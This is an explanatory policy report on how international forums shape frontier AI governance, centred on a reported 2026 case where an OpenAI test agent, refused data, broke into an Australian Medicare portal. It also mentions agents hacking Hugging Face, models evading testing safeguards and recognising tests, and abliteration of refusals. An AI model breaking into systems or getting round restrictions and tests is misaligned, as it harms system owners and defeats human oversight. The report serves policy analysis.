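# How international forums spread frontier AI governance practices, and whether national policy follows

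## What must a government know to govern frontier AI?

Frontier AI governance means deciding which risks from the most capable AI systems a society will accept, and holding the companies that build those systems to that decision. Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them, so a model that counted in 2023 may not count now. Many of the systems that worried governments in 2026 were agents, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser or a command line and work through a task in many steps without a person approving each step.

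Only a few companies build frontier AI models, and most countries have none of these companies. Officials therefore learn much of what they know about the models from other governments, scientists and the developers themselves, often at international forums such as the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Whether this learning changes national policy depends partly on what there is to learn.

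### The basic terms

In a risk assessment, a developer or regulator identifies how a model could cause harm, estimates how likely and severe the harm is, and judges whether the risk is acceptable. Someone assessing a coding model might ask whether an unskilled criminal could use it to lock a hospital out of its records, how often such an attempt would succeed, and what a week without records would do to patients.

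A model evaluation is a narrower, structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might put an AI agent on a practice network with a known security flaw and count how often it breaks in. The count feeds into the risk assessment, but it doesn't measure how many real networks have such flaws.

Developers publish their own rules in safety frameworks, which describe how they assess severe risks and what they will do when a model reaches predefined thresholds. For example, a company might promise to restrict access to any model that can break into well-defended systems on its own.

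An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced models and advises ministers. The UK founded its institute in November 2023, and Australia's opened in early 2026. The names vary. The UK now calls its institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one has changed its name twice.

Best practice means a method that a recognised group recommends. Suppose several institutes recommended that developers warn the victim of a breach before they finish investigating it. Early warning would then be best practice, but someone would still have to measure whether it reduces harm.

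### What a government has to find out

A government that wants to act has to find out what the models can do, how they could cause harm, which safeguards work, what has already gone wrong and which legal tools exist, and different people know about each of these.

Developers know most about what a model can do, because they can run it before release, with its safeguards off and with as much computing as the test needs. A weak test makes a strong model look harmless, so testers adjust prompts, tools and settings until the result shows what the model can do, a process called capability elicitation. Academics mostly get the public version, through the same interface as any customer. Even the institutes had trouble getting access at first, and in April 2024 many developers had still not let them see their most advanced models before release. Staff are also scarce. Japan's institute employs about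 23 people, and Australia's has A$29.9 million for four years. When the Australian government proposed independent checks of models in November 2026, the head of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

Knowledge of how a model could cause harm is spread more widely, and governments have some that developers lack. How dangerous a model that can break into computers is depends on how secure those computers are and who is trying to get in. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, issued more than 4,400 warnings of possibly malicious activity in a year, up 80% on the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. No AI company can see Australian networks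 in that detail, and the agency knows much less about unreleased models than the companies building them. Secrecy on both sides keeps them from combining what they know. Developers guard their methods from competitors, and the Australian government had still not published its full review of the incident described below when it announced its response. The prime minister suggested that national security was the reason.

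A government can learn whether a safeguard works only if somebody tries to defeat it, which usually takes the developer's cooperation. Without such a test, the government has only the developer's word. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October 2026 that the company now monitors models in real time during training. He said this had let it warn the state of New South Wales of an intrusion within 48 hours (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). That is encouraging, but it is one case, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many intrusions the monitoring missed.

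How much a government needs to know about frontier AI depends on the task. Australia's Department of Home Affairs advised agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected" and pointed them to existing security guidance, as iTnews reported in *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. The advice seems sound for an agency protecting its own servers, but it would not help a regulator who has to judge whether a developer may release a model.

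Most of the record of what has gone wrong is in developers' logs, which are too large for any ministry to read. OpenAI searched billions of past training and evaluation runs for misbehaviour by its agents. Anthropic told the same committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for breaches of Australian government sites and found none. Outsiders cannot confirm either result without the logs and the computing power to search them. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, complained in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* that Australians were relying on "the goodwill of OpenAI to tell us what's happening".

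A government knows its own statutes, but it may know much less about how they apply to an act that no person intended, or about what other states have tried. Australia considered mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, then dropped them in its National AI Plan. It chose to rely on existing privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety laws, plus a safety institute that could advise but had no statutory powers. In IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, compared the approach to regulating drones with road rules, while Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed it for avoiding the complications of writing new law for a technology that is still changing. In April 2026, ministers confirmed in the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026)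 that established laws would remain the foundation.

The European Union, by contrast, has given its AI Office the power to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run evaluations and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Australian officials can read about these powers in the statute, but only the Europeans can find out how well they work, by using them.

### The Australian portal breach

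An incident in 2026 exposed each of these gaps. In June, in an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research public medical spending. The agent lacked a public model's usual safeguards. It broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where the agency Services Australia provides figures on the national health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not public. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The dates up to 19 September in the table come from government emails and text messages tabled in parliament, which Information Age set out in *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

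| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | What Australia needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal | That OpenAI was running such a model against live websites; that the portal had a flaw; that an intruder was inside |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | That OpenAI had found it |
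| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public | That this message was no ordinary bug report |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily sweep | Which other parts of government should hear at once |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, rate the impact "low", alert the Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | Whether the model had done the same elsewhere, and whether it could do so again |
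| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | What the agent's behaviour implied about the model, and how complete OpenAI's account was |
| 24 September | The public learns of the breach | Whether anyone had broken a law, and whether the law fitted the case |

For nearly eight weeks, OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done, and only better monitoring inside the company or better detection at Services Australia could have shortened that time. OpenAI then took about four more weeks to report the breach. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and Kwon told the committee that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach technical counterparts. No rule required OpenAI to report sooner, and both OpenAI and Anthropic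 acknowledged to parliament that notification was at their discretion, as CNA reported in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Australia accounts for the last nine days. On 19 September an adviser to the responsible minister texted to ask whether Services Australia had brought in the AI Safety Institute. The agency's chief information security officer answered that it had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying and containing a cyber incident. Those were reasonable priorities for a security team, but they meant that the lawyers heard of the case before the AI Safety Institute, the one body Australia had set up to understand advanced models.

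The "low" rating shows how much the assessment of an incident depends on what the reader of the report already knows. The rating was fair as a measure of lost data, since OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Someone used to testing agents would have focused instead on the fact that a system with an ordinary research question met a restriction and went around it. A briefing for the minister on 18 September described the breach as having no regulatory implications. Less than eight weeks later, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a new regulator.

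Officials also had little means of checking OpenAI's account. In its email of 10 September, the company reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords or keys), and the minister's briefing repeated this. In late September, OpenAI published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime.

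Part of the failure had little to do with AI, and foreign expertise on frontier models would not have fixed it. Somebody got into a government server in June and no one in government noticed. Albanese said the investigation would examine why. National auditors had earlier found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", as Information Age reported in *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*.

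### Why governments look abroad

The plainest reason for governments to work together is to pool expertise. An institute with a few dozen staff cannot test every model for every danger, so it gains from a partner that has already built a test or seen an incident. A country can learn from some partners while teaching others. Australia and Singapore renewed a cybersecurity agreement in 2026 that covers information sharing, joint exercises and training, and Australia is also helping Pacific states train their public servants, according to CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*.

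Governments also share the risks of frontier AI, which cross borders. An American company's internal test ended up on an Australian server. The Straits Times reported that in October 2026 governments and companies hurried to patch serious flaws in a programming language behind much of the web, which someone had found with the help of an OpenAI model. The flaws affected every country that used the language in the same week, whether or not it had a policy on AI.

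States may also favour a common standard because they fear acting alone. A state that regulates first may lose investment or anger a larger power, and a common standard spreads that risk. Australia had reason to worry about both. Washington had criticised its ban on social media for children under 16, and the Australian government wanted American AI companies to invest in research there, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, though, and Australia announced binding rules anyway in November 2026.

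A government can hear of a practice, and even agree to it, without adopting it, as mandatory incident reporting in Australia shows. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told members of parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, including mandatory reporting. It plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until parliament passes it and somebody has the job of receiving the reports, Australia has not adopted the practice in law, even if companies report voluntarily. Governments can also drop a proposal before it becomes law, as Australia did with mandatory guardrails. A minister's signature on a summit declaration is evidence that a government agrees to a practice, but evidence that it has adopted the practice has to come from a statute, a budget, an institution or the way officials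 do their work.

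## Where do governments discuss frontier AI, and what do they agree?

Governments discuss frontier AI in several overlapping forums, and almost everything they agree to there is voluntary. The table lists the main forums. The only treaty listed, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and doesn't single out frontier models.

| Forum | Members | What it produces | Binding? | How follow-up works |
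|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit series | Whoever the host invites | Declarations, company pledges, new projects | No | Depends on the next host |
| Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | 38 mostly rich countries, plus others in its AI partnership | Principles, definitions, data on national policies | No | Permanent staff track what countries do |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US, with the EU taking part | Leaders' statements; the Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers | No | Companies can report on their own practice through the OECD |
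| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Leaders' declarations | No | The next presidency chooses whether to continue the work |
| United Nations | 193 countries | General Assembly resolutions, a scientific panel's reports, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No | Later meetings of the Dialogue and the panel |
| Council of Europe | 46 European countries; others can join the convention | A framework convention on AI | Yes, for countries that ratify it | A conference of the parties |
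| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) | AI safety institutes and similar bodies | Joint tests and testing methods | No | Further rounds of testing |

Thirty researchers, many of them from Oxford, argued in January 2025 that only the summit series was devoted to the most capable systems (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, 2025). That was a fair description then, but other forums have since taken up the subject. G7 leaders met the heads of AI companies at Évian in June 2026 (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*, 2026). In September, the UN Security Council held a meeting on AI, and the UN's scientific panel published a brief on the loss of human control (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). The summit series still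 has the longest run of declarations on frontier AI, so it's the easiest place to see how governments' priorities have changed.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The UK convened the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Kenya. The text is mainly about the dangers of the most capable models. It describes a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The signatories agreed only to identify shared risks, study them together and develop policies in light of them, which could differ by country, and they set no deadline except for meeting again.

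Governments produced two texts at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, which put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as linked goals. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement that described risks more precisely than anything from Bletchley. It covered models that could help a terrorist group obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. The ministers wanted to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe without added safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China had signed at Bletchley but signed neither text in Seoul. AI companies separately promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.

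France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and held it in Paris in February 2025. The final text, which Canada's Prime Minister's Office published as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), lists six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation, jobs and environmental sustainability. The word "safe" appears there as one of seven adjectives for what AI should be. The new projects were a platform for public interest AI, an observatory for AI's energy use and a network of observatories for its effect on work. The statement includes praise for the Bletchley and Seoul summits' work on safety but no thresholds.

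Sixty countries and organisations, including China and India, signed the AI summit communique. The United States and the UK declined (Katz, 2025, *US, UK refuse to sign AI summit communique calling for 'global governance'*). Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation of American technology companies in his speech. The British prime minister's spokesman said only that the two sides could not agree on every part of the text.

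India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries endorsed its declaration, this time including both the United States and China. The declaration calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and focuses mainly on spreading the benefits. Critics have claimed that it uses neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety". Even if they are right, the wording matters less than what the signatories undertook to do. The Paris statement of a year earlier uses the word "safe" but doesn't call for anyone to test or restrict a dangerous model, so the subject had already changed by then.

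### Was the change a mistake?

Summits with broad agendas attract more countries. Participants from more than 100 countries came to Paris, while 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration. A government with no AI company has little to contribute to a discussion of thresholds, but it has an interest in computing power, training and the effect of AI on jobs. A minister who attends because of computing power may also meet people who test models. Velasco and colleagues wanted the series to stay focused on advanced AI, but acknowledged that a summit only about safety could look preoccupied with the negatives.

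The American endorsement in New Delhi also matters because most of the leading developers are American, and a declaration that the US government rejects is unlikely to affect how it treats them.

Still, the change of subject probably didn't bring the United States back. Both the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, the most alarming of the four summits' texts, but the United States refused to sign the much milder Paris statement. The change of president in January 2025 explains the American decisions better than the wording does. Four summits are also too few to support a rule about which subjects win signatures.

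Widening the summits' agenda had a drawback. The Seoul ministers had started work on thresholds and set themselves a date, but when it came the host had other priorities. Velasco and colleagues had warned that a wider agenda could pull the series into disputes about issues such as social media and replace a small group of frontier developers with a large crowd of technology companies. Their update, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), welcomes the growing participation in Paris and New Delhi but argues that it should not displace sustained work on frontier AI. That seems right, because high attendance is a good reason to hold a broad summit but not to drop frontier risk from the programme.

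### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Safety returned to the diplomatic agenda in autumn 2026, outside the summit series. On 21 September, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a statement at the UN. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, Anthropic and Meta had reported break-ins by their own models, and in September several technology leaders had called for slower development. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes these events as the background to the statement.

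The full text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), fits on one page. It observes that capable systems have recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real computers, and it makes these requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
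- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). The countries included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later the count was 21 countries and the Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Hindustan Times noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.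 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Mistral are all based in those four countries, so the signatories were mostly addressing companies based outside their jurisdictions.

The Call came out with Anthony Albanese's signature two days after his office learned of the Medicare portal breach. The breach may have made him more willing to sign, or he may have agreed to the text before he heard about it. Either way, his signature did not oblige any company to report such an incident.

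The wording about testing has a similar gap. The Call says that testing before deployment should be mandatory, but lists this among the things companies should do. A company can promise to test its own models, but only a government can require its competitors to do the same. The request to governments covers standards, transparency and access to expertise, but not legislation.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). That agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities because states have agreed by treaty to admit them. The signatories of the Call agreed to explore creating such an institution for AI, but left open what its inspectors would examine and which thresholds would trigger a meeting. The Hindustan Times pointed out that governments would have to negotiate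 all of this later. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea, but Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

At least one signatory, Canada, also seemed cautious. Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, reported that the country's AI minister, Evan Solomon, supported working with other countries on regulation. But when reporters asked whether Canada was leading that effort, he talked about domestic legislation, including planned rules for chatbots, and about the C$150 million his government was giving to the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio's work on safer systems.

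Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, thinks governments are pursuing the wrong remedy. He told a news agency, in a report cash.ch published as *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He thinks the EU and the United States could act immediately by enforcing European AI law and existing laws against hacking, with prison terms for executives or fines in the billions.

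His point about speed is hard to answer, and the Commission president who signed the Call already has an AI Office with the power to fine. But the remedy is available mainly to the EU and the US. Kenya cannot do much with a hacking statute against an American company, which is one reason for it to want an international body. Existing law may also be hard to apply when nobody at the company intended the break-in.

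### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, held a meeting of about 50 people, some in Paris and many by video. At the end, governments and AI companies jointly signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The French presidency presented it as the first declaration to unite company commitments behind an international response to frontier risk, according to ABC Color. This somewhat overstates its novelty, since companies had already made commitments in Seoul. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) credits those commitments and lists the September Call among the efforts it builds on.

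Official accounts differ on who signed. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister's office named six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies. The companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society organisations also signed, including Bengio's research group LawZero.

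The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which reproduces the full text, leaves out Sakana AI and adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK. The nine governments it lists are France and the eight countries whose leaders attended the meeting according to the French communiqué, so the Dutch ministry may have copied an attendance list. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) says the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the call but does not mention a signature. Six governments is therefore the safer count, although Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the endorsers. Attendance also explains a smaller number for the companies, since ten signed but executives from only seven took part.

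US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the US didn't sign the Paris Call. Neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

The Paris Call is more detailed than the September one. The strength of most of its promises depends on the qualifications attached to them.

| Subject | What the signatories promise | What limits the promise |
|---|---|---|
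| Evaluation | A common framework for testing models and managing their risks; results in a standard format and a public repository | Covers only "non-sensitive" findings; no date |
| Outside testing | Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent experts | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practice |
| Shutdown | Developers will build mechanisms to stop a model, including during training and internal use | Covers only operations within the developer's control |
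| Safety standards | Strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Requires nothing where no authority has set a standard |
| Incidents | Information sharing and early warning between companies and governments | Signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing how to classify incidents, and will explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Liability | Policymakers accept that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage | No promise to pass such a law |
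| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels for reporting systemic risks | No date |

The shutdown promise is probably the most useful, because it covers models that a company has not released. Rules about deployment would not have applied to the agent behind the Medicare portal breach. But a shutdown mechanism only helps if somebody notices the problem, and OpenAI noticed the breach far too late. It also can't help with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The signatories acknowledged a related danger in abliteration, a technique that removes a downloaded model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but they did not agree on what to do about it.

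The promise on safety standards depends on governments. Cohere, for example, has promised to follow a strict standard if Canada sets one, but it can keep that promise without changing anything if Canada sets none. A declaration like this can't spread a practice to a country whose government hasn't adopted it. At most, it makes it harder for companies to object once the government does.

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a research group, complained that the declaration is too weak to be effective, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared limits on risk. The thresholds ministers had hoped to propose by February 2025 were still missing in November 2026. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

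Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content. He told Global News that such promises fail when nobody is responsible for following up, and that voluntary standards in the industry had failed before. The Paris Call names no person or body to check in a year whether the repository exists or the whistleblower channels are open. Checking this would not require legal powers. Critics tend to conflate the lack of follow-up with the lack of penalties, though follow-up would be much easier to add.

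### How a summit works

The summit series has no treaty, no fixed membership and no permanent staff. A government offers to host, chooses the guests and themes, and drafts the declaration with the other governments. Its officials run the event and then go back to their other jobs. The next host starts with a new team and can keep or drop what earlier hosts started.

The hosts' priorities explain a good deal about the declarations. The UK was setting up an AI safety institute in 2023 and held a summit about safety. France wanted investment, and Katz reported that Macron used his summit to promote €109 billion of French AI projects. India wanted wider access to the technology. Velasco and colleagues pointed out that the early hosts knew a lot about advanced AI safety and that later ones might not. Switzerland hosts the next summit, in Geneva, and can choose its own emphasis.

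A summit gives officials a deadline. Ministers who host or attend need something to announce, so a proposal that has been stuck for months may be approved in a week. The UK announced its AI safety institute at the time of the Bletchley summit, and the US announced its own the same month. In Seoul, companies promised to present their safety frameworks at the Paris summit nine months later.

Velasco and colleagues count the two institutes and the company frameworks among the summits' achievements, and they believe the summits strengthened the position of safety teams inside companies. These are the judgements of well-placed people. Some of them worked on the process, and the group also drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits. The claims are plausible, but a government that times an announcement for a summit may have planned the policy anyway, so the timing alone does not show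 that the summit caused it.

The G20 works in much the same way, and Britain's plans for it show how much a host can try to do. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that he would use the British presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks; and the public should have reason to trust that AI serves good ends. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute. The institute is to publish details of proposed international standards in time for the G20 meeting in Miami in December.

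The United States and China both belong to the G20, which gives it an advantage over the September Call and the Paris Call but also gives each country a chance to block an agreement. Few people knew what form the compact would take, according to a Politico analysis relayed in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. An unnamed senior figure described the approach as almost a coalition of the willing, and Politico expected private talks in Miami rather than any substantial move. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027. Burnham conceded that the world couldn't wait that long, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

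### Proposals for reform

The most developed plan for repairing the summit series comes from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. In a January 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues proposed dividing each summit into two tracks. Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI. Its members would be a core group of countries, which might qualify through their AI capabilities, jurisdiction over leading developers, expert talent or regulatory experience. The leading AI companies would join them, perhaps as observers. Track 2 would cover the public benefits of AI and would be open to many more countries, and the host would set its agenda.

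The rest of the plan is about continuity. A small secretariat would stay in place between summits and work with a team from the host country. The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate as a "troika", and a committee of Track 1 members would keep a multi-year roadmap. Countries would bid to host, and Track 1 members would choose the host two years in advance. Ministers and technical experts would meet between the annual summits to check progress on earlier commitments and respond to new developments. The organisers would also keep in regular contact with the UN and the Network.

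Eighteen months later, little of this had happened. In July 2026 Velasco and colleagues found that the series still relied on informal governance, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas driven by the host, which they thought limited its long-term effect on policy. They repeated the case for two tracks, a durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings. Governments had taken one step in this direction by announcing hosts through 2028.

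What happened to the Seoul thresholds is good evidence for their diagnosis. A secretariat would have listed the proposals as unfinished business when France took over, and an interim meeting would have given someone a reason to draft them. France might still have dropped them, but it would have had to do so openly.

The two-track plan is more open to objection. The paper proposing it concedes that a separate track for advanced AI could divide the field artificially. A more serious problem is that Track 1 members would pick the hosts and set the frontier agenda, and could propose who attends Track 2 through a steering committee. A country could suffer an attack by an AI agent and still have no seat in the discussion of how to prevent the next one. Kenya signed the September Call and Sierra Leone's leader took part in the Paris meeting, so countries without laboratories are also interested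 in frontier risk. Selecting members partly by AI capability would leave many such countries in the track about benefits.

Company membership creates a conflict of interest, because developers would help set the agenda for their own oversight. Two of the memo's thirty authors were at Google DeepMind. The memo counters that the summits need the companies because the companies build the systems. Observer status seems the better compromise, since companies could supply information without voting on what governments discuss.

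Some of the summit series' problems are political, and better organisation won't solve them. The American government declined to sign in Paris and told the UN that it rejected global control of AI, and a permanent office would not have changed its position. The G7 and G20 have also lasted for decades without permanent secretariats, although they have fixed memberships and senior officials who meet throughout the year. A skeptic could therefore argue that the series mainly needs agreement among the large powers, and that without it a secretariat would only record promises that governments don't intend to keep.

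Improvisation can also be faster. Norway and Finland gathered 22 signatures within about two months of the Hugging Face disclosure, and France got companies and governments to back one text seven weeks later. A committee following a roadmap it wrote in 2024 might have taken longer, although the proposed interim meetings are meant to deal with such events.

The strongest and least ambitious part of the Oxford plan is a small permanent staff that could publish a list of what each government and company has promised, ask them every year what they have done, and publish the answers, including any refusals to answer. This would not require the United States and China to agree on anything new, and it would provide some of the people Martin-Bariteau says are missing. It would still need a government willing to pay for it and signatories willing to be named on the list.

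## How do scientific reports inform governments?

The Bletchley summit started the International AI Safety Report, which covers the science of advanced AI and has continued under every later summit host. Unlike the summits, the report has a staff that stays in place from one edition to the next. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to do similar work for all UN members. Both groups read published research and explain to governments what it shows and where experts disagree, but neither writes rules.

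### How the Safety Report is made

As host of the Bletchley summit, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the report and gave him a secretariat from its AI safety institute. The UK government (2025) agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries chose a long-term international home. In February 2026, the staff still came from the UK institute, along with a team at Mila, the research centre Bengio founded in Montreal.

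The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the procedures for producing the report. The chair decides the scope, picks the writers and settles the wording. The writers synthesise existing research and, because the field moves quickly, may cite work that hasn't been peer reviewed. They must say where experts agree and disagree, and they may not recommend policies. These procedures formally covered only the first report, published in January 2025, but the second edition followed a similar process. Bengio led its team of more than 30, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers.

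Outside specialists read the early drafts. The team then sends a consolidated draft to senior scientific advisers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel of government nominees. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), lists nominees from 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The list includes China but not the United States, although Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the text. The writers consider the comments and use them "where appropriate".

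The first edition became dated within months, and in October 2025 Bengio, Clare and Prunkl conceded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single yearly report could not keep up. They cited a study that measured software tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Between January and August, the length of task that AI systems could complete half the time rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours.

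The International AI Safety Report addressed this problem with a series of short Key Updates. The first, on capabilities and risks, came out on 15 October 2025, and the second, on risk management and technical safeguards, on 25 November (PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025)). The full second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit.

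### Who has the final word?

Under the 2024 procedures, the chair of the Safety Report and the secretariat look for consensus among the government nominees. If the nominees can't agree, the chair decides. A nominee who still disagrees can ask for a footnote or an appendix entry, but can't remove a sentence.

Scientists write the long chapters of the assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line, with the scientists in the room, and approve it by consensus. A determined delegation can therefore hold up a sentence until the others accept different wording. The UK government named the IPCC as an inspiration for the Safety Report's principles but left out line-by-line approval by governments.

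Line-by-line approval is slow and can weaken the wording, but it makes findings awkward for the approving governments to dispute later. No government has approved the Safety Report in this way, so any of them can ignore it with little consequence. According to its disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it or of its chair.

While diplomats were negotiating the UN panel, researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a compromise in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025). An advisory council could amend the panel's text by a two-thirds vote and would approve the final version, by two-thirds if consensus failed. The researchers hoped this would encourage "political buy-in". No single state could block a finding, but a large enough bloc could still remove one. For the UN panel's first report, a simpler arrangement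 gave its members full discretion over the content. That seems the better choice for AI, because a report could be out of date by the time governments finished negotiating it.

### What the February 2026 edition found

Bengio and his co-authors considered evidence published before December 2025 and found that AI capabilities were rising quickly but unevenly. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, yet struggled to count the objects in an image. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

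The half-hour figure looks inconsistent with the two hours reported in October, but "reliably" presumably requires a success rate above 50%. A minister could quote either number accurately, but the two would give very different impressions.

Much of the improvement came from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including letting a model use more computing power when answering. This matters to regulators that classify models by the computing power used to train them.

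The report expresses more confidence about some risks than others. Evidence on scams and cyberattacks comes partly from real cases, while evidence on future risks comes more from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

| Risk | What the authors found | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images | Plenty of documented misuse | How common and how severe it is |
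| Manipulation | In experiments, AI-generated content changed people's beliefs as effectively as human writing | How far real-world use will spread |
| Cyberattacks | In one competition an agent found 77% of the flaws in real software; criminals and state-linked groups already use AI | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a model would help a novice | How much material obstacles still hold people back |
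| Loss of control | Systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control lastingly, but were improving in relevant areas | Whether tests would reveal such capabilities, since models increasingly recognise tests |
| Jobs | No effect on total employment; some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations | How large future losses will be |

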